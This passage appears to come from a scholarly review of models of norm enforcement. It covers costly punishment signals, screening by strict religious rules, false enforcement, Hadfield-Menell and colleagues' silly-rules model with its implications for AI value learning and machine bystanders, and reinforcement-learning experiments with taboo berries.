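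The population settles into a mixture of punishers and non-punishers, because being a punisher brings an advantage only in groups with exactly τ + 1 of them. In those groups each punisher is indispensable, like the two buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model. In a group with five punishers and a threshold (τ) of 3, by contrast, any one of them could stop without changing the outcome. At that threshold, the mixture still achieves about two-thirds of the gains from cooperation that higher thresholds would bring. Second-order free-riders, who cooperate when they see enough signals but never punish, can displace the non-punishers but not the punishers, whose numbers stay about the same.

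An agent could also signal and then not punish, a strategy that Boyd and colleagues call a liar. A liar loses q by signaling and cooperates in the first period to avoid punishment, but leaves the punishing to others. With the values above, the liar loses 2.5c to avoid a penalty of 1.5c. The false signal may also raise the apparent number of punishers to the threshold, but the others soon see who punished and stop if there were too few. Boyd and colleagues set q high enough that lying is never advantageous.

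A modest cost is enough to make the signal credible because non-punishers always defect in the first period, so everyone who signalled must punish immediately or be found out. If serious violations were rare, a false signal could go undetected for much longer, and a single signal would need to cost more to be credible.

The result also depends on punishers losing less in total as more of them take part. If a is 1, their total loss is the same however many take part, and punishers must be much more common before selection favours them. Boyd and colleagues also assume that an outnumbered defector will not retaliate. The title of a 2014 modelling chapter on David Rand's list of publications gives the result without that assumption: *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*.

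### Keeping free-riders from joining

A group needs fewer punishers if the people most likely to free-ride never join. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) used this idea to explain why religious groups with strange and apparently wasteful requirements do so well. He treats religion as a club good, which members produce together and which is worth more to each of them when the others take part more fully. Half-hearted members contribute little but enjoy what the rest produce. The group can't easily measure devotion, but it can see whether people follow its rules about dress and diet.

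The group first announces a requirement. People then decide whether to join, knowing how attached they are to it, and those who join divide their time between the group and the outside world.

For example, suppose devoted people give a congregation eight hours a week and casual people give two, and membership is worth as much to each person as the average number of hours. With equal numbers of both, it is worth 5. Now the congregation requires clothes that outsiders find odd. This reduces the value of membership by 2 for devoted people, who spend little time with outsiders anyway, and by 9 for casual people. Casual people stay away, because membership is worth at most 8 to them before that loss. With only devoted members left, membership is worth 8 to each, or 6 after subtracting the 2, so they are better off than before the rule even though the clothes themselves produce nothing.

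Such requirements can also help when everyone is equally devoted. Suppose an hour at a meeting is worth 1 to the person attending and another 1 to the others combined, while an hour elsewhere is worth 1.5. Everyone goes elsewhere and gets 1.5, although they would each get 2 if they all attended. If a ban on secular amusements lowers the value of an hour elsewhere to 0.9, they all attend. The ban changes their incentives without revealing anything about them. The theory includes both effects, so a strict group's success does not by itself show that its rules screen members.

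Screening differs from signalling in who moves first. In the signalling model by Gintis and colleagues, members choose a costly act and observers then interpret it. In screening, the group sets a requirement for joining and people then decide whether to join. The group can pick the least demanding requirement that works, whereas observers' expectations can keep a signal more demanding than necessary, as in Spence's job market model. The group also doesn't have to interpret what each member does afterwards, because the decision to join has already sorted them.

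The entry requirement cannot distinguish one member from another, because every member has met it. It also does not select for willingness to punish. Someone choosing between groups can learn from the requirement, but a member who wants to know which neighbours would help needs other evidence.

Dilmaghani (2017) points out in *Revisiting sacrifice and stigma* that the theory explains why strict churches succeed but not why older and larger churches tend to become more liberal.

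### Advertising a punishment afterwards

In the models so far, people commit themselves before anyone has broken a rule. In *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020), punishers instead publicise the punishment they have just carried out. Agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Punishers cooperate, and give up p to reduce the payoff of anyone who defects against them by q, so here the victim punishes.

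Telling others about the punishment reduces a signalling punisher's payoff by a further θ. Some defectors are fearful, which means they cooperate with any punisher whose signal they have received and defect against everybody else, including cooperators who don't punish. In the simulations, each of 100 agents plays all the others once per generation, and agents tend to copy those with higher payoffs. A signalling punisher punishes the first defector it meets, and fearful defectors who meet it later cooperate.

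Without signals, punishment raised cooperation only when the target lost more than three times as much as the punisher. When signalling took almost nothing from the sender's payoff (θ = 0.01), close to half of the population cooperated even if punishers lost more than their targets. About 70 per cent cooperated once targets lost more than one and a half times as much as punishers. Signalling also raised agents' average payoff over most of the range, but it stopped helping when punishment was already highly efficient and signals greatly reduced the sender's payoff.

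Defectors' fear solves the second-order problem here because only punishers benefit from it. An ordinary cooperator who meets a fearful defector ends with a payoff of −1, while a punisher with a known record ends with 1. Punishers prevailed in populations with signals, but in populations without them, cooperators who never punished usually replaced the punishers once punishment had reduced defection.

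Signalling does not help against defectors who feel no fear. Let x be the share of signalling punishers in a very large population where all the others are ordinary defectors. With p = 1, q = 3 and θ = 1, punishers earn 4x − 3 on average and defectors earn −x, so punishers do better only when x is above 3/5. If they don't pay for signals, the threshold is 1/2. Signalling therefore puts punishers at a disadvantage, because they must reach a larger share of the population before they can spread, although Cimpeanu and Han interpret the higher threshold as a small advantage. If the others are all fearful defectors, punishers earn 1 from every encounter and always do better than the defectors, who earn nothing from one another.

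In the model, only agents that have really punished can send the signal, so no agent can falsely claim to have punished. If an agent could make that false claim at a signal cost of 0.01, it would get the same deference without bearing the cost of punishing, and defectors would presumably learn to ignore the signal. The good results at low signal costs therefore depend on something outside the model, such as witnesses, that makes false claims difficult.

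### Costly signals with no fixed meaning

A costly signal may spread even if it reveals nothing about the agent that sends it. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) study agents that can send any of 100 signals. The signals have no built-in meaning, and each has a fixed cost drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. Each agent inherits a tendency to send certain signals and a list of the signals it will cooperate with. In every generation, 1,800 agents meet in random pairs, send their signals, then cooperate or defect according to the signal they receive. Agents that earn more leave more offspring, with occasional mutations.

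The payoffs come from three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always pays more. In the Snowdrift game, cooperating is better if the other player defects, much as a driver stuck behind a snowdrift would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is better if the other player cooperates too. If a share x of agents cooperate on average, the games compare as follows:

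| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | Extra payoff from cooperating | Cooperation in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 − x | Partial |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 − 3x | Partial |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3x − 1 | Nearly complete |

Suppose 60 per cent of agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with senders of a signal that costs 0.4, and 20 per cent cooperate with senders of a free one. An agent that defects earns 3.4 − 0.4 = 3 on average by sending the costly signal and 1.8 by sending the free one, so the costly signal spreads. But agents earn more by defecting against its senders than by cooperating with them, so those that defect multiply as the signal becomes common. Once fewer than 30 per cent cooperate with its senders, a defecting agent earns more by sending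 the free signal. Another signal then replaces the costly one and goes through the same cycle.

Abolhasani and colleagues found that a signal's net payoff predicted how common it was more reliably than its cost did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, one agent cooperated and the other defected in most encounters. In the Stag Hunt, agents settled on a narrow set of low-cost signals, because they had no reason to exploit a convention that already gave them the highest payoff. Agents cooperated more in the two harder games when they were placed on a grid and played only their four neighbours.

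Averages alone cannot explain why any cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The extra payoff from cooperating is negative for every x, and a simplified model built on averages ends in defection. Abolhasani and colleagues attribute the surviving cooperation to new signals, whose senders briefly benefit from cooperation before defectors catch up. When they add a bonus of up to 1.4 for cooperating with rare signals, cooperation survives in the simplified model too. With that bonus, cooperating with a new signal earns more than defecting as long as x is below about 0.4. Some protection for rare signals would therefore be enough to sustain cooperation, but the bonus is an assumption tuned to reproduce the result.

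This model offers a different explanation of costly customs, in which people adopt a badge despite its cost because others currently treat its wearers well. Such customs should change often when exploiting them is profitable, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a custom of smoking arrow shafts that stays the same for generations fits the Stag Hunt better. No agent in the model punishes, so it does not show that enforcers can identify one another.

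### Enforcing a rule that almost nobody wants

People sometimes enforce a rule they privately dislike by punishing those who break it. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) call this false enforcement and trace it to a fear of looking insincere. True believers despise people who follow a norm only to win approval, so those people worry about being found out, and criticising someone else is an easy way to look sincere. A student who dislikes heavy drinking may drink to fit in, then mock those who stay sober to make the drinking look sincere.

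The model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few true believers always follow the norm. The others oppose it with a conviction S between 0 and 0.38. Let e be the share of an agent's neighbours who enforce the norm minus the share who enforce the opposite. An opponent follows the norm if

e > S,

and enforces it as well if

e > S + K,

where K, the extra cost of enforcing, is 0.125, or one neighbour in eight. If three more neighbours enforce the norm than oppose it, about two-thirds of opponents will become false enforcers. If the difference is four, nearly all will.

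Agents whose behaviour matches their beliefs instead enforce when S multiplied by the share of neighbours acting against those beliefs is greater than K. True believers have a conviction of 1, so they enforce when at least two neighbours break the norm and stop when nearly everyone obeys. At the start, all agents act on their private beliefs and none of them enforce.

If everyone can see everyone else, five true believers have no effect, because they are only half a per cent of the population. True believers would need to be about a third of the population to have much influence. Five scattered at random on the grid also have no effect. But when the five live next to one another, some of their neighbours see three enforcers, and many of these neighbours give in and begin enforcing. This puts pressure on the next ring of neighbours, and the norm spreads until nearly everyone follows and enforces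 it. The believers can then stop enforcing the norm, because its opponents now enforce it. The norm still spread when Centola and colleagues added an equal number of equally determined opponents.

Links between distant neighbourhoods make this less likely, although they help news and diseases spread. The likely reason is that one distant enforcer among eight neighbours makes e equal to 0.125, and the thresholds are too high for that ever to turn an opponent into an enforcer. Opponents need pressure from several neighbours at once, which usually comes from neighbours who also know one another.

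Having more believers can also make a norm less likely to spread. Centola and colleagues found conditions in which five believers spread the norm but 500 failed to. Believers surrounded by other believers see many people obeying, so they have little reason to enforce. The norm also collapsed when false enforcers could become sincere, because sincere people enforce less once everyone obeys, while insincere people keep enforcing because they feel watched.

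Centola and colleagues assume that agents fear exposure and do not derive this fear from incentives. Their agents respond to pressure but never judge whether an enforcer is sincere. If they did, they would eventually stop taking enforcement as a sign of sincerity. With five believers among 1,000 agents and nearly everybody enforcing, an enforcer has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of being sincere. Staying silent might still look suspicious, and that could be enough to keep agents enforcing.

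To predict whether a neighbour will enforce the same rule tomorrow, an observer may not need to know what the neighbour believes, because a false enforcer will keep enforcing the rule as long as the pressure from others lasts. But someone who mocks bright feathers because three neighbours do may not confront a thief when no neighbour is watching.

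## How silly rules help members estimate how many others will punish

A member deciding whether to stay in a group needs only to estimate how common its enforcers are, not to know who they are or why they enforce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their 2018 model around this estimate. Silly rules make the estimate more precise by giving members extra observations.

### One interaction, step by step

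The group has a fixed set of rules, and every member knows from the start which acts are violations. What members don't know is θ, the share of punishers among them. Each period has six steps:

1. Each member decides whether to stay or quit. Quitting pays 0.
2. Those who stay meet in random pairs, and chance picks a rule for each pair, either silly or important.
3. Punishers pay c to signal that they would punish a violation.
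4. Chance makes one member of each pair the victim and the other the bystander.
5. An outsider, whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the scofflaw, obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
6. Under an important rule, the victim gains or loses R accordingly. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way.

Nobody has to carry out a punishment, because scofflaws back down whenever they face a punisher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest imagining that victims always fight back but succeed only when the bystander joins in.

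Quitting is permanent because people who have left learn nothing more about the group that could change their minds. A mistaken decision to leave is therefore never corrected, whereas members who stay by mistake keep collecting evidence and can leave later.

The printed payoff formulas conflict with the description of c, the cost of signalling. According to the description, only punishers bear this cost. The formulas subtract c from a punisher's payoff as a victim and add it as a bystander, with the signs reversed for non-punishers. Since both roles are equally likely, these amounts would cancel out, and signalling would have no effect on average payoffs. That cannot be the intention, because a high c destroys groups in the simulations.

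The description is also unclear about whether punishers incur c in every interaction or only as bystanders. The order of the steps suggests they incur it in every interaction, since they signal before they know their role, and the formulas in the version Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2019 cover both silly and important interactions. A punisher in ten interactions would then incur 10c, compared with an average of 5c if only bystanders incur it.

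### Counting punishers

Members hold their beliefs about θ as a Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a proportion. It has two parameters, α and β, which work like counts of the punishers and non-punishers a member has already met. The member's estimate of θ is

α / (α + β).

After each interaction, the member adds 1 to α if the partner was a punisher and 1 to β if not.

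Beta(30, 20) and Beta(1.2, 0.8) both give an estimate of 0.6, but with very different confidence. A member with Beta(30, 20) is as confident as if they had already met 50 people, so meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 30/51, or 0.59. With Beta(1.2, 0.8), it is as if they had met only two. Meeting one punisher then raises the estimate to 2.2/3, or 0.73, while meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4, which is below the 0.5 level at which membership stops being worthwhile in this model.

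Now suppose the same unsure member has ten interactions instead of one and meets six punishers and four non-punishers. The estimate is 7.2/12, which is 0.6 again, but it now has the weight of twelve meetings. To push it below one half, at least six of the ten partners would have to be non-punishers. The following table shows how often chance alone would mislead a member who starts from Beta(1.2, 0.8):

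| People met | Estimate below one half when 60% are punishers | Estimate above one half when 40% are punishers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 17% | 37% |
| 100 | 2% | 3% |

The errors in the last column fall more slowly at first because the starting estimate of 0.6 is too high for such a group. A low estimate doesn't always make a member leave, because someone who expects to belong for a long time may accept a few likely losses to learn more.

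Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the legibility function of silly rules. Legibility is how easily an observer can tell from behaviour which rules people enforce and how reliably. The word comes from robotics, where a robot's movement is legible if an onlooker can quickly infer its goal. In a conference abstract on the same work, *Legible Normativity*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield argue that some norms may help people understand which rules are active in a community. The model covers only how reliably people enforce the rules, since its members already know every rule.

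### More observations without more danger

Density, written d, is the probability that an interaction falls under a silly rule, so at a density of 0.9, nine interactions in ten are silly on average. If silly interactions replaced important ones, members would learn no faster and would have fewer chances to benefit from the group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add silly interactions to the important ones, so that more interactions happen in the same period.

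They do this by changing the discount factor γ, which sets how much a payoff in the next interaction is worth compared with the same payoff now. A group with density d gets the discount factor

γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ).

A discount factor can also stand for the chance of another interaction. If γ is 0.9 and there are no silly rules, a member can expect ten interactions, all important. At a density of 0.9, the formula gives γ_d = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, so the member can expect 100 interactions, of which ten are important. The expected payoff from important interactions is the same at every density, but at a density of 0.9 the member gets 90 extra observations.

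The value of those observations depends on how much better the member would do by knowing θ exactly, a gain that decision theorists call the value of perfect information. Suppose a member thinks that θ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4, signalling is free, R is 1, and ten important interactions lie ahead. The member will be the victim in half of them. If θ is 0.6, the member gains an average of 0.2 each time, so staying is worth 1 in total. If θ is 0.4, staying is worth −1. A member who had to choose permanently now would expect 0 from either staying or leaving. A member who knew θ would stay only if it were 0.6, and would get 0.5 on average. A member who can learn along the way expects more than 0, and the value of perfect information is 0.5 minus what that member expects.

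Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when c is zero, this gap shrinks to nothing as d approaches 1. Their proof uses a simple rule of thumb. The member takes part in

τ = 1 / √(1 − d)

interactions, then decides once and for all whether to stay. As d approaches 1, τ grows without limit. The expected number of important interactions during this trial period is (1 − d)τ, which equals √(1 − d) and shrinks towards zero. The member therefore learns θ almost exactly while having almost no chance of being hurt. The best possible strategy does at least as well as this rule of thumb and can't do better than perfect information, so its result must approach perfect information too.

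In the example above, a density of 0.99 gives a trial of ten interactions, of which an average of 0.1 are important. A member who then follows the evidence can expect about 0.23 of the possible 0.5. At a density of 0.9999, the trial lasts 100 interactions, of which an average of 0.01 are important, and the member can expect about 0.48.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also state that a higher density of silly rules is always better when signalling is free. Their proof covers only densities close to 1, but the wider claim is plausible because members can ignore observations they don't need.

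### What signalling costs a punisher

The result changes completely once signalling has a cost. There are 1/(1 − d) interactions for each important one, so a punisher pays c/(1 − d) in signals for every important interaction. The average gain from an important interaction is (θ − ½)R, counting both roles. Staying is worthwhile for a punisher who knows θ only if

(θ − ½)R > c / (1 − d).

With θ = 0.6 and R = 1, the gain is 0.1. Subtracting the signals leaves these amounts per important interaction:

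| Density | Interactions per important one | Punisher's net gain at c = 0.02 | Punisher's net gain at c = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.0995 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.099 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 0.0975 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

A cost of 0.02 is small compared with a possible loss of 1, but at a density of 0.9 a punisher incurs it ten times for each important interaction. The total, 0.2, is twice the expected gain. A punisher could gain by staying only if more than 70 per cent of members were punishers. If only bystanders incur the cost, the total is 0.1 and punishers break even, so they still have no reason to stay.

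Non-punishers lose nothing and would gain 0.1 per important interaction, but only while the punishers remain. Once the punishers are gone, the remaining members meet only non-punishers. Ten such meetings change a belief of Beta(30, 20) to Beta(30, 30), which lowers the estimated share of punishers from 0.6 to 0.5. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, about one in ten meetings is an important interaction.

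For any c above zero, the cost per important interaction grows without limit as d approaches 1, so every group has a density of silly rules beyond which its punishers leave. The proof is therefore in tension with the case for real silly rules. A group does best with some silly rules but not too many, and it can sustain more of them when the signal has a lower cost.

### Stable groups, shaken groups and failing groups

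Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested these effects by simulating 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting, with R set to 1. They measured time in timesteps of 1/(1 − d) interactions, so a timestep contains one important interaction on average at any density. They counted a group as having survived if at least two members were left.

In stable groups, 60 per cent of agents are punishers, and every agent starts with a Beta(30, 20) belief about that share, as if the group had existed for a long time. The simulations covered 20 signalling costs and 20 densities of silly rules. As the signalling cost rose, groups with more silly rules shrank and collapsed more often. At a cost of 0.02, the groups with the most silly rules soon collapsed, while those with the fewest kept their size throughout. Members who are already confident in a correct estimate have little to learn, so silly rules give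 these groups little benefit in return for the signalling cost.

The second set of simulations is the main evidence for the benefit. Sixty per cent of agents are still punishers, but members start from Beta(1.2, 0.8), so their estimate is correct but they are no longer confident in it. Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines*, interpret this as new members arriving whose willingness to enforce the rules is unknown. When signals reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75 per cent of the groups at a density of 0.9 survived for 250 timesteps, with an average population of 50. At lower densities, even the groups that survived lost most of their members before their populations stabilised.

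A quarter of the dense groups still collapsed, and the average group lost half its members, even though membership was worthwhile when the simulation began. Silly rules made panic less destructive but did not prevent it. Because members never return, the losses from each run of bad luck are permanent.

In the third set, members lose confidence in the same way, but the share of punishers really has fallen, to 40 per cent. An average member now loses 0.1 per important interaction and would be better off leaving. At a signalling cost of 0.0005, most of the dense groups collapsed within a few timesteps, while groups with fewer silly rules took much longer to dissolve. The dense groups dissolved sooner mainly because their members found out sooner that punishers had become too few. The cost of signalling can't explain the difference, because even at a density of 0.9 it takes only 0.005 from a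 punisher per important interaction, far less than the loss of 0.1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this quick collapse adaptability. The name is reasonable if members are better off leaving, as they are in the model, where life outside the group is worth 0 and life inside is worth less. A real group might respond to the same information by recruiting punishers or persuading bystanders to act, but the simulated groups can't, because each agent's type is fixed.

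### What the model takes for granted

A punisher in this model has no selfish reason to signal, because it loses c by signalling and the benefit of having a punisher as a bystander goes entirely to the victim. B in the separating condition is therefore zero for both types, and neither would signal if it had a choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that punishers signal and non-punishers don't, and cite Boyd, Gintis and Bowles for the claim that such signals can be stable. But Boyd and colleagues' punishers must act on their signal at once, whereas nobody in the silly-rules model ever has to punish, so a false signal would go undetected.

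When members have no reason to lie, silly rules are a more reliable guide to who will punish. But if people gain allies or respect by looking like punishers, non-punishers have a reason to send the same signal. Making the signal burdensome enough to deter them would also make silly rules too burdensome to keep, because members repeat the signal so often. The argument needs a signal that takes little effort to send but is hard to fake, and the model includes no explanation of where one would come from.

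Silly rules help only by providing extra observations, so any other source of observations would help as much. Members of the simulated groups learn only about the people they are paired with. If gossip carried every signal to everyone, a single round would reveal the types of all 100 members, and silly rules would add no information. Members who could remember individuals would also soon know exactly who the punishers were, since at a density of 0.9, each member of a full group has 2,500 interactions in 250 timesteps and so meets each of the others about 25 times. The model therefore fits groups that are too large for members to remember each other, or whose members come and go, better than it fits a village.

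It also assumes that anyone who enforces a silly rule will enforce an important one. The false enforcers described by Centola and colleagues show how this could fail. Suppose 60 per cent of members correct people's clothes, but a third of those would ignore a theft, so only 40 per cent protect victims. At a density of 0.9, members who count all interactions alike will see enforcement in 58 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and will stay in a group that makes them worse off. The extra observations from silly rules will make them more certain of their estimate without making it more accurate. Without silly rules, they would see the true figure of 40 per cent.

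Members who kept separate counts for important rules would avoid this error, but they would lose the benefit of the silly ones. How closely enforcement of silly rules correlates with enforcement of important ones is therefore an empirical question. Simulations such as those in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) approach this question differently, using agents that have to learn whom to punish.

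Agents in the 2018 model also treat θ as fixed, although departures can change it. Only punishers incur c, so they are the first to find that membership isn't worthwhile. If 20 of the 60 punishers leave a group of 100, punishers make up 40 of the remaining 80 members, and nobody can expect a gain any more. A member who foresaw this would leave as soon as the punishers seemed likely to, much as depositors rush to withdraw their money when they expect others to do so. The simulated agents react only after meeting too many non-punishers.

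Treating θ as fixed also makes old evidence count as much as new evidence, which weakens the claim about adaptability. Suppose a group has had 60 per cent punishers for 50 timesteps, and the share suddenly falls to 40 per cent. Without silly rules, a member has met 50 people and needs about 50 more meetings to bring the average down to one half. At a density of 0.9, the member has met 500 people and needs about 500 more, which also takes 50 timesteps. The dense groups in the third set of simulations adapted faster because their members had lost confidence in what they knew just as it stopped being true. Members who gave more weight to recent meetings would gain from silly rules without this coincidence. If they counted only their last 20 meetings, they would replace all the old evidence in two timesteps at a density of 0.9, compared with 20 timesteps without silly rules.

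Finally, the model assumes that obeying a rule is no burden. The scofflaws are outsiders, and they lose nothing by complying. The model leaves out effort like the hours that Awá men spend on their arrows. It also leaves out lost opportunities, since silly interactions never take time away from important ones. If they did, a density of 0.9 would leave members with a tenth as many important interactions and a tenth of the benefit. The argument is strongest for rules that are easy to follow and to enforce with a glance or a remark.

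Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that all human societies are likely to develop silly rules. Their simulations support only the narrower claim that a group which already has silly rules that place little burden on members copes better when those members are unsure how many others will punish violations. The simulated groups never invent or drop rules or compete with each other, so the model does not explain how silly rules would arise and spread.

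### Two mistakes an AI system could make

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote for researchers who want AI systems to act in line with human values and often expect those systems to learn values by watching people. A system might learn arrow-making from the Awá through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. If it kept only the steps that make an arrow fly well, it would break the Awá's rules. A system that copied every step would avoid that problem, but it could still make two mistakes if it treated all rules alike.

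Important rules are likely to differ between groups only when something causes the difference, but silly rules can differ for no reason. Suppose 95 per cent of rules about dangerous driving carry over from one town to the next, but only 35 per cent of rules about dress do. If a system has seen equal numbers of both and doesn't distinguish between them, it will expect 65 per cent of each to carry over. It will therefore expect the next town to share too many of the dress rules and too few of the driving rules.

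The other mistake arises when following every rule would be too burdensome. A system that treats all enforced rules as equally valuable will presumably cut back on all of them equally. If it can follow only five of ten rules, one important and nine silly, and it chooses at random, it will drop the important rule half the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend keeping the important rules and compromising on the silly ones.

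Following that advice requires telling silly rules from important ones, and enforcement alone doesn't show which is which. Comparing groups helps, because a rule found almost everywhere is probably important, but a rule found in only one place may still protect people from a local danger. A system that mistakes such a rule for a silly one will give it up when following it becomes burdensome. The distinction has also been used in testing. *Reading the Room* (2026) cites the 2018 model among its reasons for using arbitrary norms, which language models are unlikely to know from their training data.

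### When bystanders are machines

Artificial agents may also change what people learn from one another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether adding agents that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars that join human drivers on the highway, would affect a human group in the same way as having fewer silly rules. They leave the question open. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) goes further and warns that autonomous agents in roles once held by people could strain and eventually break the norms that people maintain.

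The 2018 model allows a rough calculation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not make. Suppose a group has a density of 0.9, 60 per cent of the people in it are punishers, and machines replace 30 per cent of all bystanders. The machines ignore silly rules but always enforce important ones. If people know which bystanders are machines and disregard their inaction, they lose 30 per cent of their silly observations. For each important interaction, they have 6.3 useful silly ones instead of nine. Counting the important one, that makes 7.3 observations instead of ten, the same as if density had fallen from 0.9 to about 0.86. The only effect would be that members learn a little more slowly.

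If people instead count a machine's inaction as they would a person's, they would see enforcement in only 42 per cent of silly interactions, because people make up 70 per cent of bystanders and 60 per cent of those people are punishers. They would see it in 72 per cent of important interactions, where the machines also act. Overall, they would see enforcement 45 per cent of the time and conclude that the group was no longer worth staying in, although victims would be safer than before. With these numbers, their estimate falls below one half once machines make up more than a fifth of bystanders.

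Other kinds of machine would mislead people in other ways:

| What the machines enforce | Enforcement that members see | Real enforcement of important rules |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 72% | 72% |
| Important rules only | 45% | 72% |
| Silly rules only | 69% | 42% |
| No rules | 42% | 42% |

Machines that enforce only silly rules are the most dangerous for members, who would stay in a group that no longer protects them. This could easily happen if designers taught machines to correct breaches of etiquette but keep out of serious disputes. Making machines respect and enforce silly rules is therefore a safe default only if they also act when something important is at stake.

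It is unclear whether people would count machines together with people. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from an experiment in which people played a public-goods game in groups. The group's behaviour predicted how much players cooperated, but whether a partner was labelled as AI did not. This suggests that people can include machines when they judge what a group does. However, players saw only anonymous group totals, which gave them little chance to treat the machines separately, and the experiment did not test silly rules.

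Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggest that norms which robots learn and enforce might become fixed and change in meaning, so that people learn less about one another from them. A person chooses to frown at a breach of etiquette, but a machine may do so because its instructions require it. If machines were clearly labelled, people could count human and machine responses separately, but they would learn about machines slowly if only important interactions were informative about them. With 30 per cent machines and a density of 0.9, a member would have about 70 observations of people after 100 interactions, and about three of machines responding to an important rule.

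## Simulations in which agents learn to enforce and obey

In the 2018 model, every member knows from the start which acts break a rule, and punishers prevent violations just by signalling. Real enforcers have to learn what counts as a violation and how to respond to one. A child doesn't know which foods are taboo, and a newcomer who sees someone break a rule may react too late or punish the wrong person. Researchers have used simulations to test whether pointless rules give such learners useful practice.

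The simulations use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, acts and receives points as a reward. It acts at random at first, then gradually learns to repeat the actions that earned more points. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same world, so what one gains from an action depends on what the others have learned. The agents in these simulations see only coloured pixels and can only turn, step or fire a beam, so to punish an offender they must learn to find it, get within range and aim. Most game-theoretic models treat punishment as a single move.

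### A berry that does its harm later

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, placed agents in a world with berries of 24 colours. (They released an earlier version in 2020 as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*.) Eating a berry earns 4 points, and berries grow back so quickly that agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous, and a hundred time steps after eating one, an agent starts to earn only 1 point from each further berry. By then it has eaten many other berries and met other agents, so it has great difficulty learning which berry did the harm, a difficulty known as a credit assignment problem.

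Agents can also fire a punishing beam at one another. The punisher loses 20 points for firing, and an agent that is hit loses 35. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour in a way that the others can see but it cannot. Hitting a marked agent earns the punisher 35 points, a net gain of 15, and removes the mark.

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
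| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

A correct punishment earns slightly less than eating four berries, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than finding and eating four berries. An agent that can't yet tell marked agents from unmarked ones gains by firing only if more than 57 per cent of its targets are marked. Even a correct punishment loses the group 20 points. The group recovers this loss if the punishment saves an agent from eating about seven berries while poisoned, since poisoning reduces the value of each berry by 3 points.

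Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no taboos, so nobody was marked and firing never earned a reward. In the second, called the important rule, the poisonous berry was taboo. In the third, called the silly rule, the poisonous berry and one harmless berry were both taboo, with the same mark and the same payoffs.

The researchers trained 15 separate populations in each of the two conditions with taboos. Each population had 12 agents, and eight of them were chosen at random for each episode of 1,000 time steps. Every agent had its own neural network, which learned only from that agent's observations and rewards. Training lasted about a billion steps.

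### The order in which agents learned

Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents. They learned this fastest in the condition without taboos, where firing never earned anything. In the other two conditions, agents then got better at hitting marked agents, and the number of correct punishments rose steeply. They began to avoid taboo berries only after that, and punishments then declined because there were fewer offenders.

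Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. When the poisonous berry was taboo, the time they spent poisoned soon fell, because the loss of 35 points came much sooner after eating the berry than the poison's effects did. With the second taboo, it fell faster and reached a lower level. Early in training, agents with two taboos broke them more often than agents with one did, because there were twice as many taboo berries to eat. Later, they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one taboo.

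Once agents had finished their initial learning, groups in both conditions with taboos earned more than groups without any, even after subtracting the cost of punishment. To compare one taboo with two, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages and ran a t-test on the groups' total rewards in each. This test divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. Groups with two taboos earned significantly more in three stages:

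| Stage of training | t (28 degrees of freedom) | p | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 | 1.4 |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 | 1.2 |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 | 0.9 |

The last column follows from the t-values and the 15 populations in each condition. These are large differences, but running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. If we correct for this by requiring p to be below 0.005, only the fourth and fifth stages remain significant. The benefit therefore appears in the middle of training, when agents with two taboos have learned to avoid the poison and many agents with one taboo have not.

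### Practice at punishing

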